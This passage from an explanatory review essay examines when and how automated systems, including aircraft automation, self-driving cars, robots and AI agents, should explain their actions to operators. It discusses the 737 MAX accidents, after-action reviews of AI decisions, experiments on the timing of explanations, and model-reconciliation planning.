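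The 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee lists nine factors that contributed to the accident. One is the missing guidance on MCAS, which made it harder for crews to respond properly. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat unwanted MCAS movements as a runaway stabiliser, a known failure in which the tail surface keeps moving without a command. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it and started again five seconds later, so it did not look like the continuous movement they had learned to recognise. Pilots could have learned from a paragraph in the manual that the two failures had the same remedy.

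The other factors would have remained even if every pilot had known about MCAS. MCAS depended on a single sensor. A repair shop had calibrated that sensor wrongly, and the investigators could not establish that the airline's engineers had tested it properly after installing it. The alert that should have shown the crew that the aircraft's two sensors disagreed did not work. On the accident flight, the pilots also faced several warnings at once and frequent calls from air traffic control. The committee found shortcomings in how they flew the aircraft, carried out checklists and communicated with each other.

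The evening before the accident, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. They had not learned about MCAS either, but they cut the electric power to the tail surface and landed safely. Not knowing about the function did not make a crash inevitable, but it left a lot to chance. The crew's entry in the aircraft's log also left out details that could have helped the engineers find the fault.

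The second flight, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, crashed in March 2019 after another false sensor reading, killing 157 people. By then, Boeing and the American regulator had warned airlines about the fault and told them which procedure to use. According to the Ethiopian authorities' preliminary report, the crew cut the electric power but then could not move the tail surface by hand. Later in the flight, the electric system moved the nose down again. Even if the crew could have acted differently, the warning had not made the aircraft safe. Boeing's redesign of MCAS, which compared two sensors and limited how far the system could push the nose down, dealt with the hazard more directly than any briefing could.

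The MAX is therefore strong evidence that pilots need to know about a function that can act against them, though weaker evidence that telling them would have prevented the accidents.

### When the operator's expectations are wrong

An accurate briefing can become inaccurate before the mission ends. The dry river in Kox and colleagues' experiment is a simple case because the robot could explain the change in a sentence, which a drone under radio jamming could not do. Training also goes out of date, but more slowly, as updates or learning change the system.

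Operators may also know about a limit without expecting it to affect them. In test-track experiments with a partly automated car, 28% of drivers hit an object in their path while looking straight at it, although the experimenters had told them about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it. These drivers seem to have expected the car to avoid the object.

A shared plan can even make a deviation harder to notice. People usually ask for an explanation when the system does something unexpected. If they assume it is following the plan, they have no reason to ask, and may read ambiguous signs as confirmation. The supervisor of Miller's drone might see it circling at two hours and ten minutes and conclude that it has found a target, when it has a navigation fault. Without a plan in mind, they might ask what it is doing.

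Planning together may not prevent this. Miller acknowledges that it can lead to groupthink, in which people stop raising doubts because everyone else seems to agree. He still expects people who have worked through a plan, including what could go wrong, to cope better with surprises. The drone's supervisor would therefore ask beforehand what else could make the drone circle, and which message or instrument reading would distinguish the two cases.

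## What is an explanation worth after the event?

An explanation given after the event comes too late to change what the system did. For example, an operator might learn why an aircraft stayed level only after it has missed its descent. The explanation can still help the operator next time, repair trust after a mistake, or help other people establish what went wrong and who was responsible.

A crew landed the faulty Lion Air 737 MAX the evening before its accident. A fuller log entry might have helped the engineers and the next crew a great deal, though it could not have helped the crew who had already landed.

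### Learning from a debriefing

Armies, hospitals and airlines use debriefings to learn from past events. In a debriefing, which the US Army calls an after-action review, people work out what happened in a specific event and why, then decide what to do differently. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants in total. People who held debriefings performed better than those who did not, by an average of d = 0.67.

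The statistic d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores are spread. If crews who skip debriefings average 70 points on a simulator test, with a standard deviation of 10, then a d of 0.67 means that debriefed crews average 76.7.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe their result as an improvement of about 25%, which corresponds to a change in rank. If scores follow a bell curve, the average debriefed crew does better than about 75% of crews without debriefings, compared with 50% for the average crew without one. In the example, the average score itself rises by less than 10%.

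The effect falls to 0.54 if three unusually large results are excluded. It was also smaller in studies that measured performance objectively (0.58) than in those that relied on ratings (1.07). Many of the studies did not assign people to groups at random, so some of the debriefed teams might have done better even without the debriefing. But the average debriefing took only 18 minutes, so even a fairly small benefit could be worth having.

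It is much less clear that the result carries over to machines. Everyone in a human team can change what they do after a debriefing. Pilots can too, but their autopilot will usually do the same thing again until an engineer alters it. A human colleague can also answer questions about what they were thinking, although not always accurately, whereas with an automated system the operators have only its records, or other software's interpretation of them.

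The studies also compared debriefing with no debriefing, so they do not isolate the value of an explanation. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli counted a session as a debriefing only if people took an active part in working out the lessons, which ruled out listening to a coach explain how to improve. Reading a list of reasons that a drone's software printed after landing would not qualify either, so 0.67 is not an estimate of such a list's effect.

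### Reviewing an AI's decisions

Dodge, Khanna and colleagues at Oregon State University adapted the army's method for people who have to judge whether they can rely on an AI system. Their paper, *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (2021), sets out seven steps. A facilitator explains how the review will work and then what the system is trying to achieve. The reviewer then answers the same questions about each of the system's decisions, or each small group of them, and finishes with an overall judgement.

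The repeated part consists of four steps. The 737 crew whose aircraft missed its descent might have answered the questions like this:

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| What should happen? | The aircraft should start down at the marked point |
| What happened? | It stayed level at 29,000 feet |
| Why did it happen? | After a first guess and then an explanation: the computer still held a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet |
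| Would you let the system make this decision for you, and what would you change? | Yes, but we would check the stored altitude whenever air traffic control changes our level |

Reviewers commit to an expectation and a guess before they see the system's explanation, which makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that they had known it all along.

In a first study, 11 students with experience of strategy games used the method to review an AI playing a simplified version of StarCraft II. Many said it kept their thinking organised. Only one found it unhelpful, and that person believed they already understood the AI from playing similar games. The study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether the students learned more than they would have by looking through the explanations in their own way.

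Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, ran that comparison with 65 people who knew strategy games but had never taken a course in AI. Participants watched a replay of a game that the AI lost. The replay paused at two decisions, and each time they could study a diagram of the moves the AI had considered, the replies it expected and its estimated chances of winning. Together, the diagrams contained ten errors in the AI's reasoning. One error was a prediction that the opponent would have two units of a certain type in the next round, although the opponent had only one building that could make them, and that building could make only one per round.

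All the participants saw the same diagrams, but only 33 followed the review method. Allowing for partial credit, those 33 found 23% of the ten errors, while the others found 8%. They were also somewhat more accurate, since about 18% of the problems they reported were among those ten errors, compared with 12% for the others.

The paper's summary says that people using the method were almost six times as likely to find any particular error, but this figure is an odds ratio. A group's odds are its chance of finding an error divided by its chance of missing it, and the odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. This can make a difference look larger than percentages would. If 40% of one group and 10% of another found an error, the odds ratio would be six, although the first group was only four times as likely to find it. The method roughly tripled the share of errors people found.

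The people without the method had a full explanation and still missed more than nine-tenths of the errors. This is good evidence that what people do with an explanation matters, and that simply providing one after the event may achieve little. It is less clear which part of the method helped. Its users answered more questions, had to finish each row of the diagram before starting another, and could label the problems they found. They also spent longer on the task, though they did not rate it as more demanding, and the extra time may explain some of the gain.

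Even with the method, people missed more than three-quarters of the errors, and the experimenters had enlarged some of them because participants in trial runs could rarely find them. Reviewers of a real system would have no such help. A review that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that the system's reasoning is sound.

The experiment also tested only fault-finding, not whether the participants would supervise the AI better in its next game. Miller predicted that improvement when he proposed moving explanation into debriefings. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that could be used to test his prediction. A person and an AI partner build a house together in the video game Minecraft. The person can then replay the session from both points of view and ask a language model about the partner's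 behaviour. For example, someone who notices that the partner kept chopping wood when they already had enough can ask which phase of its plan it was in.

Gu and colleagues proposed having participants build three houses, with some using the tool after each house, and measuring how well each participant worked with the AI. They had not yet run the experiment, so their paper does not test Miller's prediction.

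### Trust after a mistake

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) asked students to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it even when it was reliable. Students who had been told why the aid might make mistakes did not lose trust in this way.

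When the aid was reliable, the explanation helped by keeping people from ignoring good advice after a few errors. However, it also increased trust and reliance when they were unwarranted.

An operator can know why an aid makes an error and still have little idea how often it happens. An aid that sometimes mistakes shadows for people might do so on one slide in a hundred or on one in three. The operator also needs the error rate and some way to recognise the slides where the problem is likely. They should then trust the aid less on slides with deep shadows and as much as before on the rest. If their trust rises on all slides, they have probably treated the explanation as an excuse. Experimenters could check this by measuring reliance separately on the two kinds of slide.

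Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2021), in *Trust repair in human-agent teams*, give another reason to be wary of measuring success by restored trust. Their participants played a game resembling a first-person shooter with an AI teammate, which failed to detect an approaching enemy. The teammate then gave an explanation, an expression of regret, both or neither. Trust recovered significantly only when the message included regret, although adding an explanation strengthened the effect. Expressing regret does not make a system more likely to detect the next enemy, but an explanation might at least help a person judge when the system will fail again.

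The four-legged robot that left the agreed route gave its explanation earlier, as it turned and before participants could know whether the new route would work. The explanation therefore prevented a loss of trust rather than repairing one.

In that experiment, trust later depended heavily on whether the mission succeeded. The explanation raised trust by 1.2 points just after the turn and by 0.8 points at the end of the mission. At that point, the gap in trust between people whose mission succeeded and people whose mission failed was 1.6 points. In the group that received no explanation, trust recovered when the new route worked.

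When the mission failed, the explanation proved wrong, since the riverbed was not fully dry. Kox and colleagues found that people who had heard the explanation lost no more trust at that point than people who had heard none. They seem to have blamed the robot for the failure but not for the mistaken explanation. If operators generally react like this, a system could keep giving poor explanations and lose little trust as a result.

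### What to record so that others can check

An air traffic controller who has to write an incident report may need to know why a system acted as it did, and so may investigators, employers and courts. Unlike the operator in a debriefing, they may have no interest in using the system again. They mainly need an explanation they can check.

An explanation reconstructed after the event can be plausible but wrong. Gu and colleagues cite two earlier projects that used language models to explain robots' behaviour from log files. Both had trouble with accuracy, and in one the explanations were clear but not consistently correct. Someone who has only the explanation cannot tell whether it is correct. To check it, they need records that the system made at the time of the action, independently of the explanation.

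Suppose the maker of the 737's flight computer says that the aircraft stayed level because the stored cruising altitude was still 31,000 feet. An investigator could check this with a record of the stored altitude, the active modes, the pilots' entries and the software version. Engineers could then put the same values into the same software and see whether the simulated aircraft stays level. If it does, they could change only the stored altitude to 29,000 feet and run it again. If the simulated aircraft then descended, that would show that the stored altitude had kept it level.

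The record of an event should cover the information the system received, its settings and instructions, the action it chose and, where possible, the rule or comparison that led to the choice. It should also include what the operator saw and did, with times. Without these details, nobody can judge the operator fairly, because it may be impossible to tell whether they ignored a warning or never received one.

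How well such a record can be used to check an explanation depends on the kind of system. One of the Minecraft partners follows a decision tree, a fixed set of branching rules, and the software saves which branch it took, so an explanation of its behaviour can be compared with the rule that produced it. Another partner uses a language model to turn a person's requests into actions. The software saves their conversation, which shows what the model received and what it wrote, but not how it got from one to the other, so an explanation of that step could be false without the record revealing it.

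The software company Cribl recommends keeping an AI agent's prompts and instructions, the information it retrieved and the output of any tools it used (*AI incidents are decision failures. Your postmortem should reflect that*). Even with these records, replaying the event may not explain it. The same prompt can produce different outputs, and people may not notice a failure until days later, when the exact conditions are gone (tianpan.co, 2026). If the same version of the model is still available, engineers can run the task many times with and without the suspected cause. That would show whether the suspected cause makes failure more likely, but not whether it caused this particular failure.

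Using the same meeting for learning and accountability creates a further problem. *Reviewing the Team's Performance*, guidance from the American health agency AHRQ, advises teams to avoid blaming individuals in a debriefing. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli explain that people become defensive and share less when they think an assessment could be used to punish them. An operator who accepted a bad recommendation without reading it is unlikely to admit this in front of someone deciding whether to discipline them, although it may be the most useful thing the designers could learn. It makes sense to hold separate meetings for learning and accountability. Good records make this easier, because an inquiry then depends less on what people are willing to say.

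### When a review is worth the time

A lesson about a system is useful only if the operator, or someone they can tell, will work with that system again. An airline pilot may fly the same type of aircraft for years, so half an hour spent understanding one puzzling descent could help on many later flights. A person who uses an AI agent once to plan a house move has little reason to learn why it chose a particular van, though they might still want an explanation if the van never came and they needed a refund.

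The system also has to behave consistently enough for the lesson to stay true. A software update can make the lesson false, and an operator who learned it well may then be worse off than one with no firm expectation. If behaviour varies between runs, a single incident is a poor guide to what usually happens, and a reviewer would have to look at several.

Finally, reviewing decisions takes time. Participants in Khanna and colleagues' experiment had 10 to 40 minutes for each decision, after a tutorial of at least half an hour, and they examined only two decisions from a game that can have 40. An AI agent running overnight could make far more decisions than anyone could examine at that pace, so someone has to choose which ones to review.

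Reviewing only the failures can teach the wrong lesson. In the experiment with the dry river, the robot made the same unplanned turn for every participant, and the experimenters had decided in advance that half of the missions would succeed and half would fail. A reviewer might therefore conclude that the robot takes reckless shortcuts or good ones, depending on whether they saw only the failures or only the successes. To judge the decision, they would need to know what the robot had detected about the riverbed when it turned, and how reliably it could have predicted that the ground would hold.

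## Is it better to explain an action just before it or just after it?

Suppose a self-driving car is about to brake for a truck that its passenger has not noticed. It could explain why a few seconds before braking or a second afterwards, in almost the same words. Either explanation would come during the trip, when the passenger may be busy with something else.

A person who hears the reason before an action such as braking has time to look up and is less likely to be startled. They may also have time to object. If the system explains afterwards, it doesn't have to predict anything, and the person already knows which action the message is about. Several experiments have compared the two directly, and some researchers have concluded that explaining beforehand is better.

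### Seven seconds before or one second after

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, put 32 people in a driving simulator built around a real car. The car drove itself, and the experimenters told participants they could not take over. Each person went on four drives of six to eight minutes, and on each drive the car did three unexpected but sensible things. On one drive it gave no explanation. On another it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example "Rerouting, traffic reported ahead." On a third it explained each action within one second afterwards. On the fourth it explained what it wanted to do, then asked for permission seven seconds later.

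Participants rated their trust in the car after each drive. The ratings differed between the four versions (p = .008, meaning that if the versions made no difference, chance would produce gaps this large less than once in a hundred tries). Trust was higher when the car explained itself before acting than when it stayed silent (p = .013), explained itself afterwards (p = .018) or asked for permission (p = .04). Du and colleagues found no significant difference between the silent drive and the average of the two drives with plain explanations (p = .482). Workload and anxiety did not differ significantly between any of the versions.

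Lionel Robert, one of the researchers, says in University of Michigan Robotics' *How can autonomous cars best communicate with drivers?* that explanations promote trust "only if they are given before the car takes actions". The experiment doesn't quite support "only", because with 32 people it could detect a medium-sized effect but might well have missed a small benefit from explaining afterwards.

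The workload result is also weak evidence about busy people, because participants had nothing to do but sit in the car. They rated their workload at 3.5 out of 20 on average. An explanation could hardly have lowered that rating, and nobody was busy enough for a badly timed explanation to overload them.

A more serious problem is that the car met different events on each drive:

| Version | What happened on the drive |
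|---|---|
| No explanation | Detour around roadworks; swerving vehicle ahead; police car stopped on the shoulder |
| Explanation before | Oversized vehicle blocking the road; detour around heavy traffic; police car approaching from behind |
| Explanation after | Police car stopped on the shoulder; truck stopping abruptly ahead; detour around a road hazard |
| Permission | Police car approaching from behind; detour because of unclear lane markings; vehicle with hazard lights ahead |

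The drives with explanations before the action shared no events with the drives with explanations after it. A truck that stops abruptly is probably more alarming than a report of heavy traffic, so part of the difference in trust may come from the truck. Du and colleagues varied the order of the drives so that no version always came last, but this doesn't control for the difference in events.

At the end, participants ranked the four ways of giving information by how much they had trusted the car with each. They again placed explanation before the action well above explanation after it (p < .001). The events probably affected this ranking less, because the question described each version by its timing. But participants could have answered from a general opinion about how a car ought to behave.

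*Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report from the same team, covers eight people. Their trust averaged 5.9 out of 7 when the car explained before acting and 5.6 in each of the other three versions, but none of the differences was significant. These were early results from an unfinished study with the same design, so they add little independent support.

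Du and colleagues point out that earlier driving experiments fit their result. Trust or acceptance rose in experiments where the car explained its actions beforehand. Moritz Körber and colleagues instead gave the explanation after the car had asked the driver to take over, and found no significant gain in trust. But their participants felt that they understood the system and the reasons for its requests better. An explanation given after the event can therefore serve its main purpose, helping people understand the system, without making them trust it more.

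### A robot that predicts its own failure

*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) compared early and late explanations of failure. Its 186 participants watched videos of a robot that was supposed to pick up a screw and put it in a tray of gearbox parts. In each video the robot failed because the screw bin was empty, someone had moved the bin, or the tray was out of reach.

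One version of the robot detected a failure only when an action did not work, and then named the failed action and the step it could not complete. A second version kept checking the conditions each action depended on, such as whether its camera image was up to date. When a condition no longer held, it named the problem and said what it would be unable to do, before trying to do it. A third version, for comparison, said only that it could not complete its task. Everyone watched all three versions, each with a different kind of failure.

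| Measure | Bare report of failure | Explanation after failing | Explanation before failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence (1–7) | 3.57 | 4.12 | 4.55 |
| Trust (1–7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |
| Explained at an appropriate time (1–7) | 3.76 | 4.35 | 5.52 |
| Helped me understand the failure (1–7) | 2.41 | 4.85 | 5.91 |
| Named the right cause: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Named the right cause: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
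| Named the right cause: tray out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

When asked which explanation they preferred, 127 of the 186 chose the early one and 49 the late one.

The last three rows are valuable because they test what people understood rather than what they felt. But the early explanation also contained more information. The late explanation said that the robot could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one, which leaves open whether the bin was empty or something was blocking the camera. In the videos with the empty bin, 52% of the people who heard the late explanation reasonably concluded that there were screws in the bin that the robot had failed to detect. They might have done just as well as those who heard the early explanation if the robot had said afterwards that the bin was empty, but no version tested this.

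Even the ratings of timing seem to reflect content. The bare report and the late explanation came at the same point, yet participants rated the explanation's timing as more appropriate. One participant complained that the robot stood still for a long time and then announced a failure without giving a reason. People may mind a wait less if they learn something at the end.

In this robot's software, the check that detects a problem early also identifies it, so an engineer who adds such checks improves both the timing and the content of the explanations. The experiment is therefore good evidence for building robots this way, but poor evidence that the same sentence works better a few seconds earlier. Every video also contained a real failure. A robot that predicts failures will sometimes be wrong and stop unnecessarily, and participants never saw this happen.

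### Hearing about something unwelcome

Stange and Kopp (2021), in *Explaining Before or After Acting?*, got the opposite result with a social robot, a type designed for settings such as language teaching or companionship. The robot did something undesirable and explained itself either before or afterwards. People found the behaviour less desirable when the robot explained it first. Stange and Kopp had expected explaining first to help, and had registered their study plan in advance.

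Further analyses, which Stange and Kopp describe as exploratory, showed that these people felt less uncertain about what would happen next. They also felt less in control, trusted the robot less and were less inclined to have contact with it.

Here, uncertainty and trust both fell, which fits poorly with the theory behind the driving experiment. Du and colleagues had reasoned that an explanation reduces uncertainty, and that people trust a system more when they are less uncertain about it.

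One possible reason is that advance notice of an unwelcome action gives people time to object. A passenger has no reason to object when told that the car will slow down for an oversized vehicle, but someone told that a robot is about to do something they dislike does, and may have no way to refuse. The results fit this explanation, but testing it would require giving some participants the power to stop the robot.

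*Tell Me Why (and What)!* (Stange, 2022), a thesis that includes this experiment, also reports one in which explanations helped. They made a robot's behaviour more understandable and more desirable, especially when they gave causes. Stange concludes that designers have to consider the social situation when deciding what a robot should explain and when.

Chen, Liao and Sundar (2024), in *When to Explain?*, also found that the best timing depends on how the system behaves. Their 303 participants judged an AI system whose performance was either biased or unbiased. Explanations beforehand seemed most valuable when the AI was biased, and explanations afterwards when it was not. A plausible reason is that a warning helps people look out for biased results, which an unbiased system doesn't produce. Giving both explanations tended to improve what the researchers call perceived trust calibration in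 either case, but raised concerns about repetition.

Perceived calibration can differ from actual calibration, because people who trust a system too much may be quite sure that their trust is justified. To measure actual calibration, an experimenter has to compare the answers people accept with the correct answers.

### Why asking permission did not win more trust

In ratings after each drive, drivers trusted the car that explained an action and then went ahead more than the car that asked for permission first. Du and colleagues had expected the car that asked for permission to be trusted most, because a driver who can refuse has more say. In the final ranking, the two cars did not differ significantly (p = .308), and both ranked above the car that explained its actions afterwards.

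In the trust questionnaire, participants rated how competent and dependable the car was and whether it would cope with other situations. A car that asks what to do can seem unable to decide, and participants judged it less intelligent than the car that explained itself first (p = .041). In the ranking, participants judged which way of giving information had made them trust the car. A person can doubt a car's ability and still like being able to say no to it. Du and colleagues suggest that the ranking may be closer to what participants meant by trust.

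The choice of events probably made the asking car look worse. One of its requests was "Unclear lane lines, reroute?", the only event in the experiment in which the car acted because it had trouble reading the road rather than because of traffic or an obstacle.

Deciding whether to give permission also takes effort, and workload ratings were higher when the car asked for it, but not significantly. In the early results from eight people, asking for permission had the highest workload score (25.6, against 16.6 for explaining beforehand), again without a significant difference.

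Most importantly, participants had little reason to refuse the car's proposals, which were all reasonable. One was to pull over for a police car with its siren on. Asking permission is useful when a system proposes something wrong and the person can tell. If every proposal is right, a veto can only block a good action. The experiment therefore included the drawbacks of asking but almost none of the benefits, which matters for anyone using it to decide whether an AI agent should seek approval for its steps.

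### How many seconds does a person need?

The researchers chose seven seconds and did not compare it with three or fifteen. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues (2025) tried to find the minimum time people need to process an explanation. Seventeen people played a computer game in which they moved a figure between three lanes to collect coins of whatever colour the screen named. On average, they took 2.58 seconds to act on a new colour. The team had predicted from their earlier model of attention that about three seconds would be enough, and they concluded that people need at least that long to process a simple explanation.

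Three seconds is best treated as a lower limit for easy cases. The players knew the rules and were expecting the next cue, and the word "red" told them what to collect without giving a reason. An average also hides the slower responses, so many people would act too late if a car allowed exactly 2.58 seconds. Small details of the task also mattered. In a simpler exercise beforehand, people averaged 1.2 seconds when the answer was the up arrow and 3.16 seconds when it was the down arrow.

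Drivers can react to a takeover request within a few seconds, but they need longer to take over fully. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch et al., 2021) summarises earlier research. Across 25 studies of urgent takeovers, drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds to take over and reacted in about three. But by one estimate, a driver needs seven or eight seconds to get into position and confirm the takeover, and 12 to 15 to take a first look at the mirrors and instruments. In another experiment, drivers took about 40 seconds to regain stable control.

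Wiehr and colleagues then tested four ways of handing over control. In their simulator, 23 drivers played a number puzzle on a tablet while the car drove itself towards a construction zone. Another vehicle nearby was behaving dangerously. A beep 15 seconds before the zone told the drivers to take over. Some versions added a notice that this request was coming, an explanation of the danger, or both:

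| Version | 30 seconds before the zone | 15 seconds before the zone | Average rank (1 = best) | Time pressure (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beep only | Nothing | Beep | 3.61 | 6.57 |
| Notice | Notice | Beep | 1.87 | 2.48 |
| Explanation | Nothing | Beep, then explanation | 2.83 | 5.53 |
| Notice and explanation | Notice and explanation | Beep | 1.70 | 5.35 |

The last two rows come close to a pure test of timing, because drivers heard the same explanation 15 seconds apart. The experimenters also mixed the traffic situations across the versions, which Du and colleagues had not done. Drivers preferred hearing the explanation earlier. One said that after the beep it was clear what to do, but the explanation was so distracting that they forgot to do it.

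The explanation's length may have been as much of a problem as its timing. The example in the paper describes the other car's lane changes, suggests that its driver may be ill or drunk, and tells the person to take over before the construction zone. The English version has 35 words, which would take 14 seconds to say at 150 words a minute. That is nearly all the time the driver had to take over. The drivers heard it in German, so this estimate is approximate, but a shorter message might have been much less distracting.

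The table also shows that the explanation added little for drivers who already had the notice. They ranked the two versions with a notice about equally, and reported far less time pressure on average when they heard the notice alone. Eight of the 23 said that the notice with the explanation took too long or contained too much information. Trust did not differ significantly between the versions. The pandemic stopped the experiment after 23 of the planned 48 drivers, and each driver tried each version only once, so the experiment could have missed modest effects.

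This makes it less clear what produced the extra trust in the experiment by Du and colleagues. When their car said "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down," it gave a reason and also warned people that it was about to slow down. The experiment didn't include a drive on which the car said only "Slowing down," so some of the benefit, perhaps most of it, may have come from the warning.

Explaining an action earlier also makes the explanation less certain. A car in town covers several hundred metres in 30 seconds. Wiehr and colleagues note that a car's map may show a construction site that far ahead, but that current systems have only partial information about what other road users are doing. A reason given 30 seconds ahead may no longer apply when the car gets there.

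### When a later message is better

*When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, September 2026) reports an experiment in which a car was designed to sometimes hold back its messages. Forty-one people rode as passengers in a fully automated car in virtual reality. They watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on a phone, or watched a video on the phone.

On some rides, the car spoke about each event as soon as it happened. On others, it followed a plan the researchers set in advance. Under that plan, it spoke immediately about an emergency vehicle, waited 20 seconds to tell passengers that they would arrive later than planned or that something was blocking their drop-off point, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a slight slowdown. For each event it announced on both kinds of ride, the car used the same recording.

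The selective car seemed much less interruptive (2.14 against 3.71 on a seven-point scale). Its communication seemed somewhat more appropriate (5.09 against 4.50) but less useful on average (3.71 against 4.51). Trust was almost the same.

The loss of usefulness came from silence rather than delay. When the car waited before mentioning the blocked drop-off, the interruption rating fell from 4.34 to 2.51, with no significant loss of usefulness. When it said nothing about the pedestrian, usefulness fell from 4.71 to 2.39, even though the passengers were watching the road and could see the pedestrian themselves. One participant valued the message about the emergency vehicle because it "confirms that the car noticed the event too". People who initially trusted automated vehicles less were less keen on the selective car.

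Small differences in these ratings should be treated with caution. Both versions treated the emergency vehicle the same way, yet passengers found the message slightly more interruptive from the selective car (2.46 against 1.90), perhaps because a voice stands out more when it is usually quiet. The falls in interruption for the delayed messages were about three times as large, so this effect is unlikely to explain them.

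None of the messages came before the event, so the experiment does not compare explaining before with explaining after. It does show that sooner is not always better. A passenger can wait 20 seconds to learn of a later arrival time because there is nothing to do about it immediately, but a warning about a sudden lane change would be useless after the same delay.

### What "before is better" holds for

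The claim that it is better to explain beforehand is best supported for trust in a system that is about to do something sensible and harmless. Even then, the evidence comes mainly from one simulator experiment in which the events differed and the early message also served as a warning. Stange and Kopp found that the claim does not extend to unwelcome actions. Drivers clearly prefer to hear early that they will have to take over, but they seem to care less about hearing why.

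There is no good evidence that people understand a reason better because they hear it a few seconds earlier. The people who understood the robot's failures best had also heard more about them, and Körber's drivers felt they understood more after a late explanation.

None of these experiments measured how well operators do their most important task, which is to stop a system that is about to do the wrong thing. The car in the simulator always acted reasonably, the people watching the robot could not intervene, and Wiehr's drivers had to take over every time. Only an explanation given beforehand can help someone stop an action that cannot be undone. But that depends on the person using the time to check the reason instead of simply feeling reassured by it. Kox and colleagues' robot kept people's trust by explaining its change of route, even on missions that were about to end in quicksand. If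 explanations beforehand generally have this effect, they could make operators slower to step in.

An experimenter could test whether hearing the reason beforehand helps by having the system propose a wrong action on some trials and letting participants stop any action. Half of the participants would hear the reason before the action, and the other half would hear only what the system was about to do, equally far in advance. If the reason helped, the first group would stop more of the wrong actions without stopping more of the right ones.

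## How can a machine work out what to explain?

The computer on the 737 that missed its descent stored the whole programmed flight, but the crew needed to know only that the cruising altitude was still set to 31,000 feet. Even when a message is well timed, the system has to select the right fact from everything it could report.

Planning software has traditionally justified a plan by showing that it follows from the software's own information. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this a soliloquy. It suits a programmer who already knows what the software knows, but an operator often objects to a plan because they have different information, so this kind of justification may not answer the objection. Chakraborti and colleagues proposed model reconciliation, which finds the differences that make the plan look wrong to the operator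 and corrects only those.

### Correcting what makes a plan look wrong

In this work, a model describes a planning problem. It contains the starting situation, the goal and the possible actions, including what each action requires, changes and costs. The robot plans with one model, and the operator judges the plan with another, which is part of their mental model. The software has to work with an approximation of the operator's model.

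One of the researchers' examples is a robot called Fetch, which may topple over if it drives without first tucking in its arm and lowering its torso. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To move a block, Fetch picks it up, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. The tucking looks pointless to an operator who doesn't know that Fetch may topple over. To justify the plan, Fetch only has to tell the operator that it must tuck in its arm before driving.

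The method can be written compactly. Let R be the robot's model, H the operator's model and π the robot's plan. C(π, R) is what the plan costs according to R, and C\*(R) is the cost of the cheapest plan in R. A plan that cannot reach the goal has infinite cost. The robot needs to explain itself when both of these hold:

- C(π, R) = C\*(R): the plan is the best one in the robot's model.
- C(π, H) > C\*(H): the operator's model contains a cheaper one.

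An explanation is a set of corrections that turns H into a model, H′, in which the plan is closer to being the best. The explanation is complete if no plan is better in H′, so that C(π, H′) = C\*(H′).

Every correction has to agree with R. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this rule, the software could persuade the operator with statements that contradict its own information. The rule can't guarantee that a correction is true, because R may be wrong. If a robot's sensors register a shadow as rubble, the robot will explain its detour by reporting rubble.

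### Three routes

Suppose an operator believes that a robot can reach its destination by route A at a cost of 4, route B at 7 or route C at 9. In fact A is blocked, B costs 10 and C costs 12. The robot takes B, and the operator wonders why it did not take A.

| Corrections the operator has heard | A | B | C | Route that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 7 | 9 | A |
| A is blocked | Blocked | 7 | 9 | B |
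| A is blocked, B costs 10 | Blocked | 10 | 9 | C |
| A is blocked, C costs 12 | Blocked | 7 | 12 | B |
| All three | Blocked | 10 | 12 | B |

"A is blocked" is a minimal complete explanation, meaning that no smaller set of corrections would make the robot's plan look best. But if the operator later learns that B costs 10, they will wrongly think the robot should have taken C, because they have corrected their belief about B's cost but not about C's.

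Telling the operator both that A is blocked and that C costs 12 prevents this. B then looks best whether the operator thinks it costs 7 or 10. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can overturn it. This explanation is also minimal, because neither fact would be enough alone.

A minimal complete explanation may be enough for a single decision that the operator will not revisit. A monotonic explanation is safer when the operator will keep learning about the same area, for example from other robots' reports. But even the monotonic explanation leaves the operator expecting a cost of 7 when the actual cost will be 10. If the costs are minutes, the operator may wonder after eight minutes why the robot has not arrived. The method makes the robot's plan look like the right choice, but it does not necessarily give the operator an accurate forecast,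 which many operators need just as much.

A simpler method would correct only the operator's mistakes about actions in the plan. Here it would produce the single statement "B costs 10", which makes the robot's choice look even worse. Reporting every difference would avoid this problem, but the list could be very long.

### Searching through the corrections

To find a minimal complete explanation, the software starts with the operator's model uncorrected, then tries each correction alone, then pairs of corrections, and so on. Each time, it works out the best plan in the resulting model, and it stops as soon as the robot's plan is as good as any other in that model. To save time, it first tries corrections that affect actions in either the robot's plan or the plan the operator would expect.

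The search for a monotonic explanation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from the robot's model and adds back the operator's mistakes, looking for the largest set that can stay uncorrected without ever making another plan look better. In the example, it can add back the belief that B costs 7, but not the belief that A is open or the belief that C costs 9, which would make C look better than B at its true cost of 10. The explanation must therefore correct the beliefs about A and C.

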